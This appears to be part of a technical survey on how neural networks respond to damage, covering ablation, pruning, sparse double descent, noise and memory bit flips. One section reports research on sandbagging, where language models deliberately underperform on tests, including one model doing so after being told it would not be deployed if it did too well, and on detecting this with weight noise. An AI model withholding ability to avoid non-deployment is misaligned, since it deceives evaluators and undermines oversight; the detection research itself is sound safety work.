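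There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026 of the random-ablation result. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) damages MNIST networks in several ways, but its subject is task difficulty. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) is closer, though it examines what is stored inside one network. Each memorised example is very sensitive to weight changes in a few directions, but those directions differ between examples. Averaged over many examples, memorisation therefore lies in flatter directions than general skills do. Removing the flat directions reduces the network's recitation of its training data, but it also harms arithmetic and factual recall. This is compatible with the 2018 result, which compares networks rather than abilities within one network, but it means that "memorised material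 is fragile" is too simple.

### Damage to single classes

Morcos and colleagues also looked at units that respond mainly to one class, such as a unit that is active for dogs and little else. They scored each unit by comparing its average output for its favourite class with its average output for all the others:

selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

Selective units were no more important than other units. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might be a misleading way to understand networks.

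Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides damage to individual classes. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed one unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. The classes are equally common, so a 0.2-point drop in overall accuracy equals about 73 points summed across all 365, and these two classes account for roughly half of that. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

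The worst result among 365 classes will always show some drop in accuracy, even by chance. Each class had 200 test photographs. If removing a unit changed 10 answers in every class, each equally likely to become right or wrong, the largest drop would still be around 5 points. A drop of 23 points is well beyond that, and chance would not explain why the most affected classes are rooms with beds.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the other group's finding that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the effect on the worst-hit class well. Two networks can therefore have the same damage curve even if one loses a little accuracy on every class and the other can no longer recognize bedrooms at all. Plotting the accuracy of the worst-hit class beside the average would show the difference.

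Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) described a partial replication in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* and gave another reason for the weak correlation. They trained 50 networks per setting on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing pictures, and 35 on CIFAR-10. Selectivity was again a poor indicator of a unit's importance across a whole network, but within a single layer of a ReLU network, the more selective units mattered more. Later layers contain more selective units, while Morcos and colleagues had found that ablation does more harm in earlier layers, so pooling the layers can hide the relationship within each one, an example of Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues also found a few cases in which fixing a unit at its average output did slightly less harm than fixing it at zero. Morcos and colleagues had found the reverse in their CIFAR-10 networks,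 so two ablation curves are comparable only if both experiments replaced the lost units with the same value.

### The order of removal

Zhou and colleagues then removed units in the order that most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units reduced accuracy on that class by 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing randomly chosen units had almost no effect. The removal order can also change which of two networks appears more resistant to damage.

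Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, trained 80 networks, many of them with partly shuffled labels, on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. For each class, they ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by their activity on that class, then removed units starting with the most active. Networks that generalised well lost accuracy on the class after fewer removals than those that generalised badly. Morcos and colleagues saw the opposite when they removed units at random.

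An invented example shows how both can happen. Network P relies on 10 of its 100 units to recognise cats and can no longer do so once 8 of those 10 are removed. Network Q relies on 50 of its 100 units for the same task and fails once 10 of those 50 are removed.

| Order of removal | P fails after about | Q fails after about |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 8 removals | 10 removals |
| Random | 73 removals | 20 removals |

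P represents cats compactly and redundantly. Random damage usually misses this representation, but targeted damage hits it immediately. Zhao and Zhang likewise expected networks that generalise to concentrate each class in a few units.

Zhao and Zhang also removed the least active units first, and estimated the gap between training and test accuracy from the area between each network's two curves and the points where the curves turn. The estimates correlated with the true gap at 0.979 on the 72 networks used for fitting. Much of that correlation probably comes from the networks trained on shuffled labels, which have very large gaps. They also tested five ImageNet networks with correct labels and found correlations of 0.97 or higher. But these networks formed a series, each trained with one fewer aid, such as dropout or altered copies of the images, so almost any measure that worsens at each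 step would correlate about as well.

A 2026 experiment varied the order for connections instead of units. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, worked with networks that have only 1% of the possible connections in their three sparse layers, or about 28,000. After each pass through the training data, the weakest connections disappear and the same number of new ones grow. One training method places the new connections at random, and the other predicts useful places from the existing pattern. Both reached nearly the same accuracy on four collections of small images, so the baselines hardly differ:

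| Order of removal | Shape of the curve | Which method held up better |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weights first | At its minimum after about 1–5% of connections | Prediction on two collections, random growth on two, all by small margins |
| Random | Gradual decline to the minimum at about 80% | Prediction on three, no clear difference on the fourth |
| Smallest weights first | Only a minor loss even at 80%, then a steep fall | Random growth on all four |

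Neither method produces more robust networks in general. Random growth is the better choice if the network will be compressed further, and there is a slight reason to prefer prediction if random faults are expected.

Sulyok and colleagues attribute the pattern to the sizes of the weights. Random growth leaves more medium-to-large weights, so the weights that remain after the smallest are removed are stronger. This is plausible for removal by size. For random removal, they argue that the same networks have a larger number of important weights to lose. But random removal takes the same expected share of the large weights from any network, so this part of the explanation is incomplete. They did not test either part by changing the weights directly.

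They also damaged the networks by shuffling weights and by adding noise, and report that the two curves cross. The crossing means very little because shuffling and noise have no common scale of severity. They favour prediction in their results section but random growth in their discussion, so it remains unclear which training method copes better with noise.

Retraining does not always erase the effect of removal order. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), removing the 10% of units with the largest weights left two ResNets at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, chance level, even after 20 further passes through the training data. Retraining restored accuracy when any other band of units was removed instead. The study concludes that the high-weight units are irreplaceable. But a new ResNet with random weights learns a great deal about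 CIFAR-10 in 20 passes, so lost knowledge can't fully explain the failure. The removal must have left the networks unable to train, perhaps by cutting off most of the signal at some layer.

### Pruning tolerance as a predictor

Removing the smallest weights first usually lets a network lose the most weights before its accuracy falls. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) studied what can be inferred from how many weights a network can lose this way. They define "prunability" as the smallest fraction of its weights a network can keep, without retraining, before its training loss rises by more than 10%. Loss is the penalty that training minimises, and it depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether it is right. Prunability is therefore one minus a tolerated severity, measured by training loss instead of accuracy,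 so a low value means a tolerant network.

A test on 324 networks trained on CIFAR-10 ranked them by prunability and by the gap between training and test error. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.65, so prunability put about 82 of every 100 pairs of networks in the right order. Random pruning gave a τ of 0.58, and tolerance of weight noise gave 0.43. Two other measures did better. The training loss summed over all of training gave 0.71, and the distance from the training images to the nearest point where the network's answer changes, which takes much more computation to measure, gave 0.81.

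The networks differed in five training settings, and varying these one at a time gives a less impressive result:

| Setting varied | τ for pruning smallest first | τ for weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Altered copies of training images | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Most of prunability's predictive power comes from dropout. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing and also improves generalisation, so it could produce the correlation without either effect causing the other. Kuhn and colleagues tested this by measuring how much information prunability adds about the gap once the training settings are known. It scored only 0.03, against 0.18 for the distance measure, so they consider a direct causal link somewhat less likely. Prunability is therefore unlikely to help much in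 choosing between networks with the same dropout rate.

### Changes of equal size

Pruning and weight noise both change a network's weights, but tolerance of one predicts generalisation better than tolerance of the other. To find out why, Kuhn and colleagues pruned some of a network's weights, then restored those weights and changed them at random by the same total amount. For example, setting weights of 0.3 and −0.4 to zero moves the pair a distance of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A random change of the same size might move them to 0.6 and 0 instead.

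In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, pruning usually raised the loss more than a random change of the same size. But pruning sometimes lowered the loss on test images, which the random changes never did. Kuhn and colleagues suspect this explains why pruning is the better predictor, but left the question for later work.

Part of the extra harm is simple geometry. Pruning moves weights straight towards zero, while a random change to thousands of weights is almost unrelated to their original values. Suppose the pruned weights account for a share f of the sum of all the squared weights. The cosine of the angle between the old and new weights, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed, is √(1 − f) after pruning and about 1/√(1 + f) after the random change:

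| Share f | After pruning | After an equal-sized random change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Heavy pruning removes most of what the network learned, whereas the noisy network still contains all its original weights plus the noise. Under light damage, both networks keep nearly the same amount of what they learned, so any difference in accuracy must have another cause.

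The direction in which a network's weights are changed can greatly affect how much accuracy it loses. Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020), in *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, changed all the weights of a network by a total distance of 1, first in random directions and then in the direction they calculated to be most harmful. VGG-11, a convolutional network with 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, kept 88–91% after random changes and fell to 13% after the targeted one. A smaller MNIST network with 98% accuracy fell to about 97% after random changes and to 70% after the targeted one.

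Their calculation starts from the fact that, for a small change, the squared shift in the network's output is

shift = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + … + cₙ²λₙ

where n is the number of weights, each c is the size of the change along one of n perpendicular directions, and each λ is the network's sensitivity in that direction. A random change of length 1 puts on average 1/n of its squared length in each direction, so its expected effect is the average of the λs. The worst change puts everything into the largest. If a network had 10,000 weights, one λ of 100 and the rest zero, the random change would shift the output by 0.01 on average and the worst one by 100.

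Distance in weight space therefore gives pruning and noise a common axis, which they otherwise lack. Equal distances don't mean equal harm, so matching by distance shows which form of damage does more harm for the same change in the weights. Damage can instead be matched by effect, as Lambon Ralph and colleagues did with word–picture matching, to show how the harm differs when its overall amount is equal. Distance works best for comparing two forms of damage to the same network. Comparing two networks raises the rescaling problem again, because a network with larger weights moves further when it loses the same connections.

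### Plateaus and cliffs

Raghavan and colleagues also deleted units until their networks failed. A network with one hidden layer of 400 units, trained on MNIST, lost only about 10% of its performance when 80% of the units were gone, and broke down sharply beyond about 90%. VGG-11 showed no loss until about 60% of the units in any one layer were gone, and then also collapsed. These percentages don't show that the small network is more robust, because the tasks differ and VGG-11 kept its other layers intact.

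No single rate describes such a curve well. Suppose the small network's accuracy starts at 98%, falls to 88% at 80% damage and ends at 10% with every unit gone. Accuracy falls by about 0.1 points per percentage point of damage on the plateau and 3.9 afterwards. The average over the whole range is 0.9, which is far from both rates.

A sudden fall in accuracy can look gradual because of how it is measured. If damage severity is tested at intervals of 10 percentage points, an 80-point fall in accuracy can't look steeper than 8 points per percentage point of damage, however sudden it is. Averaging over damage draws flattens the curve further. Suppose each damaged copy of a network drops from 90% to 10% accuracy all at once, but at a different severity, spread evenly between 50% and 70%. Mean accuracy then falls by 4 points per percentage point of damage, although no single copy declines gradually.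 That slope reflects how much the draws differ, so an experimenter should plot some individual draws before describing a decline as graceful.

The choice of axis also affects how abrupt the loss of accuracy looks. For the 400-unit network, the steep drop fills only the last tenth of an axis showing the percentage of units removed. The same drop fills more than half of an axis showing how many times the number of surviving units has halved.

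The useful numbers for such a curve are the drop-off point, the width of the fall and the height of the plateau. A study could define the drop-off point as the severity at which accuracy is first 5 points below baseline, and the end of the fall as the severity at which it is within 5 points of chance. Plateaus can also vary within a single design. Dropout lengthened them in Morcos and colleagues' networks. *Dynamical Alignment* (2025) randomly deletes the pulses that units send each other in a brain-like "spiking" network, and reports a curve with a plateau in one operating mode and a very different shape in the other.

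Raghavan and colleagues link the cliff to what they call break-down acceleration, the rate at which the network's sensitivity grows as the damage proceeds. It rises steeply where accuracy collapses, but that alone explains little, since both are measurements of the same collapse. For stronger evidence, they adjusted the surviving weights during the damage to keep the acceleration low. VGG-11 then stayed above 87% accuracy despite losing filters and units whose loss otherwise caused a breakdown. So the cliff marks the point where the remaining units, with the weights they had before the damage, stop working together, even though there are still enough of them to do the task.

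## Experiments in which damage raises accuracy

Damage usually lowers a network's accuracy, slowly or all at once. But in some experiments a damaged network beats the intact one, or accuracy that has already fallen recovers as the damage gets worse. Retraining can cause this, and so can noise that happens to undo an earlier fault or the effect of an instruction to perform badly. Sometimes the apparent improvement comes only from testing many damaged networks and reporting the best.

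### Pruning and retraining on mislabelled data

He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, found a curve that falls, rises and falls again. They gave 20%, 40% or 80% of the training images a wrong label and trained a network on them. Then they removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, retrained the network, removed 20% of the remaining weights, and so on. Sparsity after k rounds is therefore 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 36% after two rounds, 89% after ten and 99.6% after 25. They divide the curve into four phases:

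| Phase | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Similar to the unpruned network | Similar to the unpruned network |
| Critical | Still high, but about to drop | Falls, then begins to recover |
| Sweet | Lower, as the network can no longer fit every label | Rises to a peak |
| Collapsed | Falls steeply | Falls steeply |

Training accuracy measures how often the network's predictions match the training labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. A network that has memorised every label scores 100% on the training images, while a better classifier that has learned the true classes perfectly and memorised nothing scores 80%.

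In the Light Phase, the network has more than enough weights and memorises every label, including the wrong ones. In the Critical Phase it has barely enough to do this, and overfitting lowers its accuracy on new images the most. With fewer weights still, it can't fit every label. The wrong labels are the hardest to fit because they follow no pattern, so the network stops fitting those first and its test accuracy rises. Eventually too few weights remain to fit even the true classes.

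A larger share of wrong labels moved the Critical Phase to lower sparsities, which fits this explanation, since memorising more wrong labels takes more weights. It also generally moved the Sweet Phase to higher sparsities. He and colleagues found the same shape under four ways of retraining. They also found it when they chose the weights to remove by gradient or at random, so it doesn't depend on finding weights that matter little.

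It is less clear why overfitting peaks where it does. A popular explanation is that pruning leads training to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. To test this, He and colleagues put the pruned weights back and continued training in small steps. The networks left their sparse solutions and overfitted badly, which should not happen if those solutions were flat. He and colleagues suggest looking instead at how far training moves the weights from their starting values. On MNIST, this distance peaked around the point where test accuracy was lowest. On CIFAR-100, it had no such clear peak, possibly because of the ReLU rescaling problem.

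All these curves include retraining, so the rise is not evidence that cutting connections improves a network as it stands.

### When the dip disappears

He and colleagues rarely saw the dip when the labels were clean, and few other pruning studies have reported one. With clean labels, the dip may be no larger than the ordinary fluctuations between neighbouring sparsities. The Critical Phase is also narrow, and the Sweet Phase usually lies beyond 90% sparsity, so a study that tests only a few sparsities could miss both.

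The length of training also matters. The dip appears in accuracy at the end of training, but when He and colleagues plotted the best accuracy each network reached during training, only a slight dip remained. Two laboratories could therefore prune the same network and publish curves of different shapes if one reports accuracy after the last pass through the data and the other reports the best accuracy from any pass.

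Quétu and Tartaglione (2023), in *DSD²*, varied the size of the network. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, shallow or narrow networks showed only the Sweet and Collapsed Phases, and the dip appeared as the networks got deeper or wider. This makes sense if the dip requires a network large enough to memorise the wrong labels. They also state that the best network lies in the Light Phase when fewer than 15% of labels are wrong and in the Sweet Phase above that. However, their best network on CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels was not in the Sweet Phase.

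A penalty on large weights removes the dip in some networks. Quétu and Milovanović (2023) report in *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* that it worked for a small network on MNIST but not for ResNet-18 on CIFAR, even when the penalty was strong enough to hurt accuracy overall. The penalty also worked for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, but it made them harder to compress. With 10% wrong labels, the best accuracy under pruning was 74.5% at 99.3% sparsity with the ordinary penalty and 71.5% at 86.6% sparsity with the stronger one.

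Distillation was more reliable. It trains a "student" network to match both the labels and the outputs of an already trained "teacher". In Quétu and Tartaglione's experiments, this removed the dip at all three levels of label noise, even when the teacher was unpruned.

The dip also occurs without deliberately scrambled labels. Quétu and Milovanović saw a similar curve on CIFAR-100N, which contains real mistakes by human annotators. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023) reports that the error curves of different networks on MNIST coincided at their lowest points, so the original network apparently had little effect on the quality of its best pruned version. Those pruned networks' confidence matched their accuracy on noisy labels, while the full networks were overconfident.

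### Noise that repairs a crude network

Accuracy can also rise without any retraining, as Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues show in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They chose two pairs of handwritten digits by how similar the images look. The easy task was telling 0 from 7, and the hard task was telling 7 from 9. For each task, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units from 100 random starting points and plotted the median accuracy. Chance accuracy is 50% because each task has two classes.

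They also made a crude copy of each network by replacing every weight with its sign, so that 0.9 and 0.001 both become +1, and −0.3 becomes −1. The easy-task copies still worked fairly well, but the hard-task copies scored close to chance. Then they damaged the originals and the copies in three ways.

Pruning the smallest weights hurt the original hard-task networks much sooner than the easy-task ones. As more weights were pruned, the sign-only copies for the easy task could gain accuracy, while those for the hard task stayed near chance until a certain sparsity, where they improved abruptly. At some sparsities they beat the original networks with the same share of weights removed.

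For the noise test, Jankowski and colleagues added a random number between −a and a to each weight, then took the sign of the result. Noise much smaller than the usual spread of the weights changed nothing, and noise much larger than the spread pushed accuracy towards chance. Noise between these extremes made both kinds of copy more accurate.

They compare this rise in accuracy with stochastic resonance, an effect known from lasers, chemical reactions and the climate. A detector that responds only above some threshold will miss a weak signal. A little noise lifts the signal's high points over the threshold, but too much noise drowns the signal, so detection works best at a moderate noise level. The accuracy curves also rise and then fall as damage increases, but that alone doesn't show that the two effects have the same cause.

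In the third test, Jankowski and colleagues left out the noise and flipped the signs of the smallest weights, starting with those closest to zero. Accuracy in the sign-only copies peaked again. Flipping signs in order of size involves no chance, so the effect does not require randomness. The result also suggests that noise acts by flipping the signs of small weights, because moderate noise often flips the sign of a weight near zero but rarely that of a large one.

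A hypothetical unit shows how flipping the signs of weights can raise accuracy. The unit outputs "seven" if its total input is positive and "nine" if it is negative. Its ten large weights, each of size 1, together contribute +10 for a seven and −10 for a nine. It also has 100 tiny weights of size 0.01, 60 positive and 40 negative, and each receives an input of 1.

| Version of the unit | Contribution of the tiny weights | Total for a seven | Total for a nine | Correct answers |
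|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.2 | +10.2 | −9.8 | All |
| Signs only | +20 | +30 | +10 | Sevens only |
| Signs only, tiny weights pruned | 0 | +10 | −10 | All |
| Signs only, half the tiny weights of each sign flipped | 0 | +10 | −10 | All |
| Signs only, after noise that randomises the tiny signs | 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 | +10 on average | −10 on average | About 84% |

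Replacing each weight with its sign gives the tiny weights as much influence as the large ones, and a slight imbalance among the tiny weights then determines every answer. Pruning removes the tiny weights, while flipping or noise evens them out. Stronger noise would randomise the large weights too, and accuracy would fall to chance. Jankowski and colleagues similarly interpret the disturbance as suppressing misleading signs among the small weights, but they warn against concluding that these weights matter most.

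Their other tests support this. Pruning at random, or from the largest weight down, did not improve the sign-only copies. Multiplying the smallest 70% of weights by random factors improved the hard-task copies, but doing this to the smallest 90% quickly made every network worse, presumably because that group includes weights the networks need. Networks with 32 or 128 hidden units gave similar results.

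In these digit experiments, damage raised accuracy only in the sign-only copies. Reducing their weights to signs had already damaged them severely, and the later damage undid part of that harm, so "damage improves accuracy" would still be a misleading summary. The original networks had little room to improve, since they were already above 98%. Jankowski and colleagues had also stopped training at the step with the highest test accuracy, which makes a further rise on the same test images unlikely.

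In the same paper, the most severe damage was not always the most harmful. In DistilBERT, a language model used here to find names in text, flipping some of the signs in the layer that encodes word positions lowered performance, but flipping all of them largely restored it. Jankowski and colleagues suspect that a complete reversal cancels out in later layers. In a network with two linear layers, flipping every sign in both cancels exactly, because (−w₂)(−w₁)x = w₂w₁x.

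### Noise that uncovers a withheld ability

Researchers say a language model is sandbagging when it fails a test it could pass, because somebody instructed or trained it to fail. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed adding noise to a model's weights to detect sandbagging. Noise should lower an ordinary model's accuracy. In a sandbagging model, some noise may raise accuracy by disrupting whatever causes the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact.

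They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001, and ran the whole sweep five times with new noise. Their score is the improvement ratio:

φ = highest accuracy at any σ in any of the five sweeps / accuracy without noise

This is the highest retention anywhere in the data. In most tests, the underperforming model had an instruction to answer badly, and the control was the same model with an instruction to answer well. Tice and colleagues report significant gains in all 17 such combinations of model and test, although their table lists 18. The ratios ran from 1.18 to 10.29 for the underperforming models and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the controls. Some examples, including models that underperformed for other reasons:

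| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | φ, underperforming | φ, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | Instruction | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Training | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | Training | 5.00 | 1.00 |
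| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Incentive | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The two trained models are "password-locked", meaning they perform properly only when the prompt contains a password. Their controls are the same models given the password. Mistral Large had no instruction to fail, but it received a note that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved 20 of 30 problems, while two noisy copies solved all 30.

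The most impressive ratio in the table, 10.29, is also the hardest to interpret. It requires a starting accuracy below 10%, while guessing among four options gives about 25%. Noise that reduced such a model to guessing would therefore raise its accuracy. The ratio could reflect a rise from 7% to 72%, or one from 2.4% to 25%, which would not be evidence of recovered ability. Readers need the raw accuracies to tell which happened. The mathematics results are more convincing because the answers are open-ended and guesses rarely succeed.

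A chance gain also raises the ratio of damaged to undamaged accuracy more when the baseline is low. A gain of five points gives a ratio of 1.5 for a model that starts at 10%, but only 1.07 for one that starts at 75%. The controls had instructions or passwords that let them do well, so they had less room to improve. A weak model with the same low baseline would be a stricter control.

The ratio is also a maximum, whereas a damage curve is a mean. Some noisy copies do better, which is enough to reveal an ability but doesn't mean that noise helps on average. The ratio from a single sweep was higher than the highest control ratio for the same model and test 82% of the time. This rate was lowest for Llama 8B among the models (61%) and for school mathematics among the tests (58%). On models left out of its training data, a classifier was right about 96% of the time using the ratio from five sweeps,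 and about 85% using the ratio from one.

Tice and colleagues found no single noise level that suited every model. In three cases they studied further, the best values of σ were 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0052. The largest is for a password-locked model, for which they injected the noise differently and used an approximate conversion, but the other two differ by a factor of three. Some variation is expected, because they didn't scale the noise to the size of each model's weights. The best accuracy also kept rising as they tried more noise draws, up to 100, at a different rate for each model and test, so they have no general rule for how many draws are enough.

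*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides a later, limited check on reliability. One team trained models to underperform and mixed them with ordinary models, and another team tried to tell them apart. The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they already knew which models were which. They thought it showed promise but found no strong evidence that it would have let the detecting team win. With ten models and one detecting team, they could not estimate error rates.

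Their design does address the problem of controls. Each underperforming model had a password that raised its accuracy by at least 10 points on one or more tests, so the researchers knew the hidden ability existed. One of the ordinary models was a small network with extra layers that did nothing, so its low scores reflected its real ability. Controls also matter in the retraining experiments, because training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every underperforming model but sometimes improved the ordinary models too.

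### Peaks that come from the measurement

Suppose that damage has no effect at all over the tested range, but accuracy varies between damage draws with a standard deviation of 2 points. Every plotted point has some sampling error, so the highest point will usually lie above the true accuracy. The average height of this false peak, assuming independent and normally distributed errors, is:

| Damage draws per severity | Best of 10 severities | Best of 100 severities |
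|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

The false peak rises as more severities are tested, while averaging over more draws lowers it. Taking the best single draw instead of the average raises it further. With five draws at each of 100 severities, the best of the 500 results would be about 6 points too high. Tice and colleagues addressed this by running the same search on the controls. The control ratios of up to 1.14 suggest how large a gain can appear when there is no withheld ability to recover.

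A smooth bump in the accuracy curve can also arise by chance. Some experimenters draw one set of random values and multiply it by larger and larger factors to increase the severity of the damage. Neighbouring points then have similar random errors, so the curve may rise and fall smoothly even without a real effect. More draws won't remove errors due to the choice of test items. If a test set has unusually many items that the undamaged network gets only narrowly wrong, accuracy can rise in draw after draw, even though it would not rise on another test set.

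In worst-case tests where severity is the maximum number of connections cut, the true minimum accuracy can't rise with severity, so a measured rise means the search failed to find the minimum. Suppose a search finds five connections whose loss reduces accuracy to 40%, but the lowest accuracy it finds with up to ten cuts is 48%. The true minimum for up to ten cuts must be 40% or lower, because cutting only those five is still allowed.

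Searching for the worst damage gets harder as the damage grows. A network with 100 connections has about 230,000 times as many sets of ten as sets of five, so the same number of trials covers a far smaller share of the larger sets. An experimenter can remove the false rise by carrying forward the worst damage found so far to every larger severity. The corrected curve may still be too high, since the search could have missed worse damage at every size.

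### What a peak does to the scores

A hypothetical network has an accuracy of 70% up to 30% sparsity, 60% between 30% and 80% sparsity, and 75% between 80% and 99% sparsity, after which its accuracy collapses. If the threshold is 95% of baseline accuracy, or 66.5%, the network's tolerated severity is 30% when defined by the first drop below the threshold and 99% when defined by the last point above it.

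In one of Quétu and Tartaglione's experiments, with 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a rule that stopped pruning when performance dropped produced a network with 36% sparsity and 60.2% accuracy. Continuing to prune through the dip produced one with 99.6% sparsity and 74.5% accuracy, but took ten times as much training.

Average accuracy depends on how the horizontal axis measures pruning. The invented network averages 65.9% between 0% and 99% sparsity, below its baseline. Averaged over rounds of pruning that each remove a fifth of the remaining weights, its accuracy is 70.5%, slightly above the baseline. The second average is higher because the stretch at 75% accuracy takes up two-thirds of the rounds but only about a fifth of the sparsity axis.

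An artificially low baseline also distorts the scores. The sign-only copies for the hard task start near 50%, which is chance, so damage can barely lower their accuracy. Their tolerated severity may be the highest tested, and their average accuracy divided by baseline can exceed 1. They could beat the original networks on both scores, even though only the originals can do the task. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because it means dividing by a number close to zero.

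A model that withholds its ability gets a similar advantage. If it could score 75% but scores 30%, it keeps 95% of its baseline by staying above 28.5%, whereas it would have to stay above about 71% if it performed normally. For curves with a peak, it is therefore safer to publish the raw accuracies, the position and height of the peak, and the severities at which accuracy first falls below the threshold and last rises above it.

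### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to check for a false peak is to measure the gain again on fresh damage draws. An experimenter can use half the draws to find the severity with the highest accuracy and the other half to measure the gain there, preferably on new test items. The second half should reproduce most of a real gain but almost none of one due to luck. The gain should also appear at nearby severities that were not used to find the peak. If accuracy peaked at σ = 0.0012, for instance, it should normally still be above baseline at 0.00115 and 0.00125. Plotting the individual draws also helps, because a withheld ability may reappear as a large gain in only one draw out of ten, which hardly moves the mean.

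Training accuracy helps to distinguish sparse double descent from cases where noise repairs a crude network. In sparse double descent, training accuracy falls while test accuracy recovers, because the network loses the wrong labels it had memorised. If the experimenter knows which labels are wrong, scoring those images separately gives a sharper test, since the network's agreement with the wrong labels should fall first. When noise repairs a crude network, both accuracies should rise, because the noise restores what the network originally learned. Repeating the experiment without retraining also separates the two effects, since the sign-only copies improved without it.

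The order of removal can also distinguish them. He and colleagues found a dip and recovery even when they pruned at random, whereas the sign-only copies improved only when the smallest weights were removed first. A peak that appears only with that order suggests that small weights have too much influence, as they do after crude rounding.

An undamaged control shows whether accuracy has risen above what the network could already do. For a sign-only copy, the control is the network with its original weights. For a model told to fail, it is the same model told to do well, and for a password-locked model, it is the model with its password. An investigator who suspects sandbagging usually has no such control, because they don't know whether the model can do better. The closest substitute is a set of models that are known to be weak and have the same low baseline. If the same noise sweep raises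 their accuracy much less, luck and guessing are unlikely to explain the suspect model's gain. But the gain still wouldn't prove that anyone had made the model underperform, because a model can also score below its ability without anyone intending it.

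## Engineering tests of hardware faults and compressed language models

Engineers usually test a damaged network to make a decision, such as whether to run it on a memory chip that makes occasional errors, or whether to replace a large language model with a compressed version that fits on a cheaper machine. They need to know how much damage the network can take before it stops being good enough. The answer depends heavily on which faults they simulate and what they ask the damaged network to do.

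### Storage errors and the tolerated error rate

Memory chips sometimes return a 1 for a stored 0. Error-correcting codes repair these flipped bits but need 10% to 20% more storage. In 2017, Qin and colleagues tested whether neural networks could do without such codes, using 40 corrupted copies of a network at each error rate.

They also tried a low-overhead safeguard. Each weight occupied 16 bits, and they used the last one as a check bit, set so that the number of 1s was always even. If the count was odd, at least one bit had flipped, and they set the whole weight to zero. The table gives the highest error rate at which accuracy stayed at or above 95% of baseline.

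| Task | Without the check | With the check | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.012 | 0.021 | 1.75 times |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 50 times |
| Telling cats from dogs | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 250 times |
| Film reviews, errors in the recurrent layer | 0.012 | 0.015 | 1.25 times |
| Film reviews, errors in the word-encoding layer | 0.012 | 0.023 | 1.9 times |

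If a chip gets one bit in 10,000 wrong, the CIFAR-10 network is fit to run on it only with the check. Accuracy measured at one error rate wouldn't show whether the network is fit to run on a chip with a different error rate, and an average over many error rates would include some that a given chip never has.

The safeguard reduces the damage from bit flips by setting a weight to zero when it detects them. Qin and colleagues stored each weight as a position on a scale from the network's smallest weight to its largest, so a flip in the leading bit moves the weight by half the length of the scale. Most weights are close to zero, so setting one to zero usually moves it much less. At the tolerated rate of 0.021, about 25% of the digit network's weights contain an odd number of flips, so the damage is mostly random pruning at 25% sparsity. Another 4% of the weights have an even number of flips,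 which the check misses.

Qin and colleagues concluded that more sophisticated networks and datasets are more vulnerable. Without the check, the tolerated rate does fall by a factor of 12,000 from the digit task to the cats-and-dogs task. But the networks differ in task, size and architecture, so these tests don't show which of the three matters.

### How the number format changes the curve

Many networks now store their weights as floating-point numbers, which use some of their bits for an exponent. The 16-bit format BF16 has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RangeGuard* that flipping one fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size, but flipping the top exponent bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Qin and colleagues had avoided floating-point storage for this reason.

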